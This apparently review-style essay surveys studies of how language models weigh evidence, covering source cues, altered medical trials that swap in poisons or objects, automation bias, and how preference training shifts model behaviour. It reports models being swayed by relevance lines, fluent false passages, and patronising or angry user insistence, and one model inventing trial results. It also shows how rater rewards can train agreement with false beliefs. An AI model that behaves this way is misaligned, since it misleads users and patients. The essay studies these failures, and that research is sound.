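Web readers rarely know how often a source has been right, so they have to judge it by other signs. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested which signs influenced models of that time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and passages from real web pages that supported "yes" or "no". Each model received one passage from each side and had to choose an answer. A passage's win rate was how often the model chose the answer that the passage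 supported.

The researchers then had a language model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective raised the win rate no more than adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, and sometimes lowered it. But adding an opening line stating that the passage was about the user's question raised the win rate substantially. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people value.

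People's trust in references is reasonable on a real page, because references take effort to collect and let a reader check the claim. In this experiment, however, a language model added them on request, with no new research behind them. They gave no more reason to believe the passage, so the models were arguably right not to give it more weight. A neutral tone is a weaker sign of quality, since lobbyists can write in one as easily as scientists can.

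Relevance to the question, which did influence the models, is a worse cue than either. Some attention to relevance makes sense, because a passage that doesn't address the question is poor evidence. But an opening line that repeats the question adds no evidence, and anyone who wants to influence a model can write one. A retrieved page can also contain commands, so a model must be able to tell text it should read from instructions it should follow.

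The comparison with people is also indirect. Wan and colleagues relied on earlier studies of how people judge websites, and they removed the web addresses and publication dates that a human reader would probably look at first.

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) criticise the wording of Wan and colleagues' questions because they think it could push a model towards one answer. This matters less for the comparison of original and edited passages, because a slanted question would affect both. Triedman and Shmatikov wrote neutral questions on 107 debatable issues and gave nine models human-written arguments from authoritative sources. The arguments changed the models' positions on many issues. The researchers call this open-mindedness, but they don't treat a high score as good in itself, because a model that changes its position easily is also easy to manipulate.

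Wan and colleagues doubt there is a simple fix. People disagree about which websites are credible, and users may not want a model to choose for them. A model can reduce this problem by giving its reasons. If asked about the ferry, it could say that the ferry probably runs on Sundays, that the three sites that list no Sunday service all repeat the same timetable, and that it's worth checking with the operator before setting out.

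### A scientist, a spiritual leader and an empty statement

Titles are another substitute for a track record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) compared six models with data from an earlier study of 10,195 people in 24 countries. The participants had rated meaningless statements that sounded profound, such as one about "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Some saw a statement attributed to a particle physicist, and others saw the same statement attributed to a spiritual leader.

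Guan's 301 participants rated the scientist's statements 4.34 on average and the spiritual leader's 3.69, on a scale from 1 (not at all credible) to 7 (extremely credible). Each model rated the statements twice, once while playing those participants and once as itself, which gave twelve sets of ratings. The spiritual leader scored higher in ten sets, and the other two showed no real difference. Guan then rewrote the statements with words from physics, such as "entropy" and "decoherence", which left them just as meaningless. After this change, the scientist scored higher in ten of the twelve sets, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings had dropped.

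When people prefer the scientist, they rely on expertise, which is often a good guide to the truth. A physicist's word is good evidence about particles, and most people can't check such claims themselves. But it can't make a meaningless sentence credible, so the human participants were applying a sound habit to a case where it doesn't work.

The models' habit of matching the speaker to the vocabulary is no better. When answering as themselves, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B gave the scientist's version of the original statements the lowest possible rating and the spiritual leader's version a rating between 4 and 7. A careful reader would have given both a low rating. The models may have been judging whether a spiritual leader would plausibly say such a thing rather than whether to believe it. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the result may not hold for other wordings.

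In another experiment, Guan replaced titles with track records. Two people in an invented village forecast a river's level for 20 weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other 10. The models then judged natural and spiritual explanations of local events, for example that a summer fever came from the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. Five of the six models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credible, on a 100-point scale, when the better forecaster supported them than when the worse one did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points.

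Low prior odds explain only part of this. Taken at face value, a record of 18 out of 20 would multiply the odds by 9, raising a claim from 5% to about 32%. The models must therefore have treated skill with rivers as weak evidence of reliability about spirits, which is reasonable. That skill is arguably weak evidence of reliability about fevers too, so it is surprising how much they trusted the forecaster on fevers. When Guan described a village where spirits exist, the gap remained in four of those five models.

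Guan's remaining experiment is relevant to using models to simulate people. Participants rated their confidence in a religious belief, then imagined a trusted expert who shared the belief calling its workings "a mystery". Their confidence fell by 0.61 points out of 7. Models playing the same participants started out about as confident as the people, but their confidence barely changed, moving by between −0.25 and +0.09 points. So a model can start with the same beliefs as the person it is imitating and still respond differently to what a source tells it.

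## A medical document that contradicts what the model knows

A model usually has no stored knowledge about the ferry whose timetables it compares, but it often has a good deal about medicine, so even a single medical document can conflict with it. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi et al., 2026) tested extreme conflicts of this kind by giving models reports of clinical trials in which heroin, mustard gas or a bowling ball replaced the original treatment.

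The trials themselves were real. They came from MedEvidence, a collection of questions based on Cochrane reviews, in which experts summarise the medical trials on a subject. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with the trials that the reviewers used to answer it. Mo and colleagues kept 203 questions with clear answers. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini replace the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials, and leave the rest of the text alone. They did this four times for each question:

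| Replacement | Examples | What a well-informed reader knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | blirbex, blazik | Nothing |
| Real treatment, usually for something else | penicillin, insulin | It works, but probably not here |
| Everyday object | bowling ball, SIM card | It isn't a treatment |
| Poison or illegal drug | mustard gas, heroin | It is dangerous |

GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the poison versions, which left 809 altered items. Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, then answered the questions. They included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model with extra medical training. In one version of the test they chose between "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain", and in another they answered in their own words.

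### Trials of ladders and nerve gas

The main measure was *evidence adherence*, the share of answers that match the Cochrane experts' answer to the original question. A model that treats "ladder" as just another treatment should score about the same on the altered trials as on the originals, and this roughly held for all four kinds of replacement.

Telling the models to answer as an experienced clinician made no difference. Telling them to be sceptical produced more "uncertain" answers, but even then, swapping in a replacement raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. Neither size nor medical training made the models noticeably more sensitive. The models whose probabilities are available were also confident, with a median probability above 90% for the chosen answer, even with the sceptical instruction.

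Mo and colleagues also checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned anything odd. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the responses, and its labels matched human labels in 90% of a sample of 70. Explicit objections were rare when the prompt contained only the question, and almost disappeared when it also included the trials. With the trials, up to 80% of responses about poisons showed no hesitation. A search of 1,600 responses found no refusals.

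One of the rare good responses noted that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and cast doubt on the article. Another response included a guess that "SIM card" might mean some flat, possibly absorbable material. A third simply started subtracting the standard group's percentage from the "ladder arm" percentage.

Without the trials, models chose "uncertain" more often, though not always because they had noticed the problem. When GPT-5-mini was asked to compare sarin, a nerve agent, with ordinary support for managing a lung condition, it answered that patients improved equally with both and supported this with trial results that it had not been given.

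The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from Qwen2.5-7B's internal state whether a word named a treatment or an everyday object. After about six mentions of "toaster" in an altered trial, the classifier consistently classified it as a treatment. Scattering the word through random sentences from other trials did not have this effect. Anyone following the text has to treat "toaster" as the name of the thing being tested, and can do so without forgetting what a toaster is, so Mo and colleagues go too far in describing the result as a loss of the model's knowledge about toasters. The test also covered only one word in one small model.

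### "What does this document say?" and "What should the patient take?"

Developers of document-based systems have good reasons to want faithfulness. A model that sticks to its documents is less likely to make things up, and documents can be newer than the model's training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match needs to rely on a document that contradicts its stored knowledge. The same is true of a model that summarises new medical research, since a trial is mostly worth summarising when it adds to or changes what was already known.

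The question in the study can also be read as a question about the documents. It begins "Given these studies", and the instructions define "higher" by what the evidence shows. If 80% of the "ladder" group started treatment and 72% of the other group did, "higher" is the right answer to that question. When the treatment is a made-up word, it is hard to see any error, because "blirbex" could easily be a new drug. Adherence also doesn't always mean recommending something harmful. If a trial reported more deaths among people who took a poison, a model that repeated this would be faithful, correct and safe. Mo and colleagues warn that a higher adherence score isn't necessarily better.

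The models' failure to comment is harder to defend. Both versions of the test left room for comments, and a person copying figures from a trial of mustard gas would surely mention the mustard gas. Most likely, somebody has altered such a report or a program has garbled it, and the user needs to know this regardless of how they plan to use the figures.

Suppose an altered report states that heroin lowered blood pressure more than a placebo did. If a researcher asks what the report says, the model should state that result and add that the drug's name looks wrong. If a patient asks what to take for high blood pressure, the report should hardly affect the answer, and the model should recommend a treatment that works and warn against heroin.

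A system therefore has to determine which question it is answering. The wording often makes this clear, and the setting can too, because a tool for writing reviews and a chatbot for patients serve different purposes. When neither makes it clear, the model can answer both questions and label each answer.

### How far one trial should change a reader's mind

Most real conflicts are less absurd than heroin for blood pressure. Suppose stored knowledge puts the odds at 99 to 1 against a treatment working, and a document has a likelihood ratio of 20 in its favour. The odds that it works become

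$$\frac{1}{99} \times 20 = \frac{20}{99} \approx \frac{1}{5}$$

or about 5 to 1 against, a probability of about 17%. Thompson and Radell (2021), in *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, use the same numbers. On their assumptions, a likelihood ratio of 20 corresponds to a trial with 40 people in each group and a p-value of 0.002, which many researchers would call highly significant. For a more plausible treatment, with odds of 2 to 3 beforehand, the same result would raise the probability from 40% to about 93%.

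Enough evidence can still outweigh stored knowledge. A second, independent trial of the same strength would raise the odds in favour of the implausible treatment to about 4 to 1.

Impressive statistics can raise the likelihood ratio only so far, because the document itself may be wrong. If fraud or garbling would produce such a report for 1 in every 100 useless treatments, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, however small the p-value. The odds against a nerve agent being an effective treatment are perhaps a billion to one, so a report that it works is almost certainly wrong.

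What to do also depends on the cost of each error. If B is the benefit of a treatment that works and H is the harm of taking one that doesn't, the treatment is worth taking when

$$\frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{doesn't work})} > \frac{H}{B}$$

At odds of 20 to 99, the benefit has to be about five times the harm. A cheap, harmless lozenge might pass this test. A treatment that a patient would take *instead of* a proven drug probably wouldn't, because the harm would then include going without the proven drug.

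Suppose instead that the document warns that a common painkiller damages the liver, with the same numbers. A 17% chance that the drug damages the liver is a good reason to switch to another painkiller while someone checks. The same degree of belief can justify both refusing a new treatment and acting on a new warning, so a model that ignored every document it found improbable would miss warnings like this one.

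### Would people object?

Mo and colleagues suggest that models should question improbable evidence "as a healthcare provider would". Copying people might make a model safer here, which reverses the usual worry about the human-like target. But Mo and colleagues did not test any healthcare providers, and no published study appears to have tested clinicians or lay readers on these altered trials. The evidence about what people would do is indirect and mixed.

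Thompson and Radell had 600 people, about half of them students, read a short news article about a therapy for weight loss. Some read about cognitive behavioural therapy, which can work. Others read about an invented "psychic reinforcement therapy", which supposedly sent helpful messages into the dieter's mind by telepathy. These are their average estimates of the chance that the therapy worked, or would work:

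| What the article reported | Cognitive behavioural therapy | Psychic therapy |
|---|---|---|
| A study still in progress | 53.8% | 47.8% |
| A positive result | 69.2% | 63.1% |
| A positive result, plus the researchers' view of its plausibility | 66.6% | 48.5% |

The positive result raised both estimates by about 15 points. A likelihood ratio a little under 2 would have roughly the same effect, so readers did not give the study too much weight. Their mistake was giving telepathy a probability of nearly 50% before they saw the result. Experience with statistics made no difference, which makes sense if readers lacked knowledge about telepathy rather than statistics. Explaining why the result was probably a fluke returned the estimate to its starting point. A language model usually has that knowledge about telepathy, so failing to use it is harder to excuse.

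Experts do somewhat better. Watts, in *Times Higher Education*, describes an experiment in which Resch, Ernst and Garrow sent academic reviewers a fictitious trial of an appetite suppressant. The methods were identical, but half the reviewers read that the remedy was a conventional drug and half that it was homeopathic sulphur. Reviewers rated the homeopathic version as less important, but their scores on eight specific points, including the methods, did not differ significantly. Garrow was surprised that the gap in the overall ratings was so small. Watts attributes the lower rating to a gut dislike of alternative medicine, but it can also be defended, because even a sound trial of an implausible remedy leaves more room for doubt. The reviewers seem to have judged the study's quality separately from its claim, although ratings of importance don't directly measure whether they believed the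 claim.

Clinicians are less reliable when the bad advice comes from a machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received error-free advice and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3%.

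The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a stronger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

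These errors were plausible, so the results don't show that a doctor would accept a trial of ladders. The judgment of an expert with time to think is still a better standard for models than strict obedience to the document. But the way experts actually behave with a machine's suggestion on the screen is a poor standard. That behaviour is also a reason for models to state their objections explicitly, because developers can't count on clinicians to catch the errors a model lets through.

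### Asking a model to check

Lai and Huang (2026) found in November, in *FutureBench*, that instructing a model to check the document can backfire. Older benchmarks disagreed about what to reward. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages to contradict models' stored answers, ClashEval (2024) tested how often false passages overrode correct answers, and FaithEval (2025) rewarded models for following passages that contradict the facts.

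FutureBench has 3,629 questions about news events. Each comes with a passage that supports the right answer, a passage that supports a false one, and a passage that doesn't settle the matter. Lai and Huang first asked each model the question without a passage to see whether it already knew the answer. Then they compared instructions. "Baseline" told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they disagreed, to give the answer it believed. "Verify" told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from the passage or decline to answer. These are the results for 1,827 questions about events that happened before the models' training ended:

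| Model | Gave the false passage's answer: Baseline | Verify | Right with the true passage: Baseline | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

Every model did worse when told to check, whether the passage was true or false. For example, one question was which caucus two members of the US Congress tried to form in 2021. Under Baseline, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" with either passage. Under Verify, it declined to answer when the passage was true and gave the false answer, "Freedom First Caucus", when the passage was false.

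But "Verify" also gives the passage priority. A fluent false passage is relevant and consistent, so it can pass the check, and the model then has to answer from it. To separate the two effects, Lai and Huang tested an instruction that gave the passage priority without a check. On 902 questions about recent events, this instruction produced more false answers than Baseline in all five models tested, and adding the check brought the number back down. The instructions also differed in their wording, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

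A third instruction warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On the older events, it recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers lost under Verify, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. Gemini 3 Flash, an AI model, wrote the passages and graded the answers. A second AI judge agreed with 92% of the grades in a sample, but no person checked the grades.

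This may help explain why the sceptical instruction had so little effect in the medical study. It told models to question the plausibility of the claims, but the multiple-choice version also told them to cite an article for each fact, which favours the articles over what the model knows. Telling models to put stored knowledge first might work better for mustard gas, but it would be a bad general rule for new research because models would discount documents that could correct them.

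When asked about events after their training ended, models gave the false passage's answer between 71.6% and 94.1% of the time under Baseline. This is hardly a fault, since a person who had been out of contact for a year would believe the passage too. The models could answer at most 10% of these questions without help, and the passage was written like a news report, with nothing to show that it was false.

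### Wording that should and shouldn't matter

Even without an explicit instruction, small differences in a prompt can determine whether a model follows the prompt or its stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to keep their stored answers more often, and 17 of the models tended to do so more often for frequently mentioned countries. Both patterns are roughly consistent with Bayes' rule if more exposure to a fact makes a model's stored knowledge of it more reliable.

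The effects of wording are harder to justify. Qwen3-14B changed how often it gave its stored answer by 95 percentage points when a plain question was replaced with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of". Expanding the false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to repeat it. It is reasonable to trust a detailed account somewhat more, because it is less likely to be a writing mistake. But anyone can write a fluent passage, and medical reports are usually long and coherent.

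Users also contradict a model's knowledge in their own words. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* presents *EoBench*, which tests 19 ways of doing so on 3,462 facts. Across 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, appeals to authority were among the more persuasive, while "might be" and "my brother believes" were among the less persuasive. A sensible listener would make the same distinctions. But the models were also unusually likely to accept "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London", and angry insistence worked well too, although neither a patronising tone nor anger is evidence. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also persuasive, but in that case the model may simply be accepting a hypothetical, as the user asked.

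In a consultation, the patient's own theory also becomes part of the context. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases with simulated patients. Turning the cases into conversations changed accuracy by no more than six points, but accuracy fell markedly in all six models when the patients expressed biased beliefs about their condition. A doctor should listen to a patient's theory because it may contain a clue, but the theory doesn't change the symptoms or test results.

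### Keeping two answers apart

A model can keep the document's answer separate from its own by writing both down. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) tests a prompt that has a model state the answer the document implies, state its own knowledge, and compare the two. The model then looks for the premise behind any conflict and gives the most reliable answer. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 69.9% to 88.0% of the time across four kinds of misleading passage. The improvement over other prompts was statistically clear for two of the four, swapped names and logical contradictions.

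Mo and colleagues tried something similar on two small models. Each model first answered from its own knowledge, then saw that answer alongside the altered trials. The models detected the problem more often but still tended to follow the trials. Pointing out the anomalies to them didn't solve this either. The researchers conclude that a fix probably requires training. That is plausible for models of that size, but two small models from 2024 are weak evidence about what larger ones can do with a good prompt.

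Another approach is to decide case by case how much to use the documents. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that can keep a model's direct answer, use the retrieved text, reconcile the two or check further. It chooses by estimating whether changing the direct answer would make it more accurate, and it has a "do-no-harm default" because the same retrieved knowledge can fix one answer and spoil another. But keeping the direct answer can also do harm, since the document may be a warning about the drug the model was going to recommend.

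A developer could test for all this with three documents: an altered trial of a poison, a genuine trial with a surprising result, and a genuine new safety warning. The developer would ask the model what each document says and what a patient should do. The model should report all three accurately, question the first, treat the second as promising but unproven, and tell the patient to ask a doctor about the third before taking the next dose.

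## Training on human approval: does it make models choose as people do?

How developers train a model after it has learned to predict text partly determines whether it questions a trial of mustard gas or simply repeats the trial's figures. A model that has only learned to predict text is called a *base model*. Given a patient's question, it might continue with three more questions, as a page from a web forum would. To turn it into an assistant, developers often train it on human approval. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind.

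Training a model on human approval may not make it choose as people do, even though people supply the judgements, because they may prefer an answer they would never have written. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, point out that people may want an assistant to be patient and thorough, while their own answers to the same questions are often brief, informal or incomplete.

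### How preference training works

In the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. A common version assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. If A scores one point more than B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that it earns high scores without moving too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

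$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \times e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, and β controls how far the model may move (a smaller β allows more change).

Suppose a user thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra. In this invented example, the old model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If agreement scores one point more than correction and β is 0.5, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the new model agrees 65% of the time. If correction scores one point more, the new model agrees only about 3% of the time. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so the same procedure can move a model towards the evidence or away from it, depending on what raters reward.

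### Better at the textbook answer, worse at the next round

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether training on human approval helps models predict what people do. They compared how well 120 base models and their further-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. One game has 20 rounds. In each round, a seller sees whether a product is good or bad and sends a buyer a message about it, and the buyer decides whether to buy.

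Each model received the rules and the history so far, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to choices such as "accept" and "reject". The version whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won the comparison. The researchers left out pairs in which neither version predicted people reasonably well. They also ran the test on one-round games and on choices between lotteries.

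| Decisions | Base version won | Further-trained version won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying on a seller's word | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two-choice games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Two-choice games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Over the first four rows, the base versions won 213 to 22. The size of their advantage varied by game. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base version's correlation was typically 0.36 higher in bargaining but only 0.11 higher in the ten-round games.

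The result seems to depend on whether the players have a history with each other. In the first round of bargaining, the further-trained versions won 61 to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. After a few rounds, people retaliate, return favours and act on the other player's reputation. Raters are unlikely to reward an assistant for retaliating, so Shapira and colleagues think that training on approval teaches a model to predict the behaviour people endorse rather than how they actually behave.

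This is one reason they call the trained models "normative". The other is that the models' predictions in the one-round games correlated more strongly with the *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The average correlation was 0.41 for the further-trained models and 0.28 for the base models. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, so leaning towards it made the predictions better.

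Behaviour that raters approve of can conflict with textbook behaviour. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which a rater would not call cooperative. Neither kind of behaviour necessarily makes good use of the evidence. If the seller's game had only one round, the textbook answer would be to ignore the message, because the seller profits from every sale. Over 20 rounds, the seller's record becomes evidence. Suppose half the products are good and the seller always praises the good ones. If the seller has praised only one in five of the bad ones, praise makes the odds 5 to 1 that a product is good. A buyer who stuck to the one-round answer would ignore this evidence.

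The study scored models only on how well they predicted people's choices, so it can't show which version of a model would buy more wisely. Someone who refuses to deal with a mostly honest seller after a single lie may be overreacting, but a model still gets credit for predicting the refusal. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of training on human approval, because the further training usually combined human preferences with example answers.

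### The same drift in other experiments

The effect also appears outside games. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In three families of models, further training usually made the models worse at predicting the participants' answers. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. In the Qwen family, however, the difference for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

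The largest losses came in experiments on language and reasoning, the subjects of most of the cases above. Some of this loss is welcome, because training to reason rewards correct answers. A model that has stopped accepting invalid arguments for believable conclusions will be worse at predicting the answers of the students tested in 1983. A developer therefore can't tell from a drop in human-likeness whether a model has become better or worse at using evidence.

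To isolate the effect of preferences, Yuan and colleagues trained two models only on answers that people had written and readers had voted on, from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They weighted all answers equally in some versions, gave popular answers more weight in others, and gave unpopular answers more weight in others still. At full strength, favoring either popular or unpopular answers made the models worse at predicting new human answers than equal weighting did. All 40 versions with randomly shuffled weights were also worse than the equally weighted ones.

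Suppose 70% of people write short answers and 30% write long ones, and a model matches this mix. If training gives long answers four times the weight, the model's mix becomes 37% short and 63% long. If short answers get that weight instead, the mix becomes 90% short and 10% long. Almost by definition, a reward that is higher for some of people's answers than for others will move a model that already matches people away from their mix.

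Yuan and colleagues trained ordinary assistant models, whose answers didn't yet match people's, to prefer the more popular of two human answers. The models' own answers moved closer to human ones in three of four settings. They did not necessarily become more accurate, since people also post wrong answers and voters may like them.

### Human-like tastes and rational beliefs

A model can also resemble people in some kinds of decision and not in others. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each. They classed every response as rational, human-like (meaning the usual human mistake) or neither.

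One preference question has two parts. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin toss that pays either another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss that loses either $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same in both parts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and the coin toss in the second.

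Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like responses to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational ones to all ten belief questions. GPT-4 did so for three of the six preference questions and eight of the ten belief questions. Larger and newer models tended to be more human-like on preference questions and more rational on belief questions.

The belief questions are closer to the use of context, because they ask what the evidence supports. Preferences are more a matter of taste, since a person may reasonably dislike risk. But the switch in this example depends only on wording, as it did with the lung cancer treatments.

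Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback made the larger models' preferences more human-like. They didn't test this, and their models also differed in size, data and design. The studies by Shapira and colleagues and by Binz and colleagues are much better evidence of what further training does, because they compared versions of the same model before and after it. The models in the NBER paper are also several generations old. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models' choices between gambles are now relatively close to the rational benchmark.

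### The case for a partner that errs as people do

A developer might still want a model to share human weaknesses. Ying and colleagues argue that people work with others by simulating what those others will think and do, and that this is easier when an AI system reasons in familiar ways. For example, an accountant knows to check whether a tired colleague has swapped two digits, but may not think to check whether a model has made up an invoice.

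A similar problem arises when a model's pattern of skills is unfamiliar. People assume that someone who can do hard sums can do easy ones. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research in which people made similar assumptions about language models and were often wrong. When people gave more weight to wrong answers, simpler models did better than GPT-4. A more capable model can therefore be less useful if its successes lead people to trust it with tasks it does badly.

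This is a good argument for predictable models, but a model can be predictable without making human errors. If it marks its low-confidence figures, the accountant also knows where to look. Shared errors also make a second check much less useful. Suppose the accountant and the model each miss 10% of mistakes. If their misses are independent, only 1% of mistakes get past both, but if they miss the same ones, the model catches nothing the accountant missed and 10% get through.

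It isn't clear that people expect a partner to make the same mistakes they do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which participants saw 47 choices, for example of one sweet over two others, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked the chosen sweet. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes people choose rationally. This evidence is indirect, because inferring someone's tastes is different from anticipating their mistakes, but it suggests that a partner with human faults may surprise people more than the argument allows.

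The other half of the case is that a model that helps or teaches people has to know where they go wrong, and this is harder to answer. Liu and colleagues asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of choosing the higher average payout, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

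A model that overestimates people's rationality this much would have no reason to print the numbers of both survivors and deaths on a leaflet about cancer treatments, because a rational patient wouldn't need both. The models date from 2024, but the results of Binz and colleagues suggest that newer ones still have this problem.

### Knowing a mistake without making it

A maths teacher knows that some pupils will add the tops and bottoms of ½ and ⅓ to get ⅖, but doesn't make that mistake. A model could in principle also anticipate human errors without making them, which would answer the case for copying those errors. Telling it to do so may not be enough, though. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models to predict what a human would do, the base versions still won 105 to 3 in two of the repeated games.

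Describing human errors to a model can even lead it to make them. Bini and colleagues gave their models a summary of the mistakes people make with gambles and told them to avoid those mistakes. On three questions about such mistakes, rational responses fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%. Simply telling the models to act as rational investors had helped slightly.

Training works better. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated examples of faulty reasoning and used them to train models for three teaching tasks. The models got better at giving the wrong answer that a particular misconception would produce, identifying the misconception behind a wrong answer, and writing plausible wrong options for multiple-choice tests. A tutor most needs the second skill, which doesn't require making mistakes itself. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur,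 a model trained on people's choices in experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even in experiments outside its training.

A simulated pupil has to make realistic mistakes, and *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes that it should also switch to the correct answer only when the teacher's feedback addresses the misconception. If the pupil adds ½ and ⅓ and gets ⅖, "Check that again" shouldn't change the answer to ⅚, but an explanation that halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes might. A trainee teacher who practised on a pupil that corrected itself after any hint would learn very little about explaining fractions.

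One way to keep knowledge and error apart is to divide them between two models. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that base models make many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do. It describes work in progress on a supervisor model that estimates how likely the simulated person is to know a given method. If 30% of ten-year-olds would know it, the supervisor lets the simulated child use it 30% of the time.

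Liu and colleagues recommend separate models, one that meets people's expectations of an assistant and one that reproduces people's behaviour. This fits the exception that Eisape and colleagues make for cognitive modelling. The available evidence favours using separate models, since no assistant in these studies predicted human error well when simply asked to.

### What hurried raters reward

Approval would be a good stand-in for the evidence if raters read both answers closely and checked the facts. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 online workers read by blurring the text until the workers moved the mouse over it. Each worker received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The workers disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers, and went back to the prompt in only 26% of comparisons. One worker, comparing answers about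 how to flavour beef patties, chose an answer that called mayonnaise a weapon over one that suggested teriyaki marinade.

The blurring made reading more laborious, so it may have increased the skipping, and a rater doesn't always need to read all of a bad answer before rejecting it. Still, the theory of good-enough processing would predict such skipping, because the task is to choose between answers and the opening paragraphs often seem sufficient for that. Raters may then fail to penalize the model for a false claim in the last paragraph.

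Length is easier to judge than accuracy. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of legal answers designed to differ in quality. They tended to prefer the better answer, but it was often also the longer one. The researchers rewrote the worse answers to reverse the difference in length, and estimated from 300 new comparisons that length was associated with about 66% of the raters' original advantage over chance at picking the better answer. Legal answers often need detail, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake, but a model trained on such choices could still learn to add words without adding detail.

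Other cues are less defensible. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that voters may favour confident answers and emojis even when the information is no better. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), even experts sometimes take lazy shortcuts when judging citations. Raters may also reward the explanation that persuades them, whether or not it is correct.

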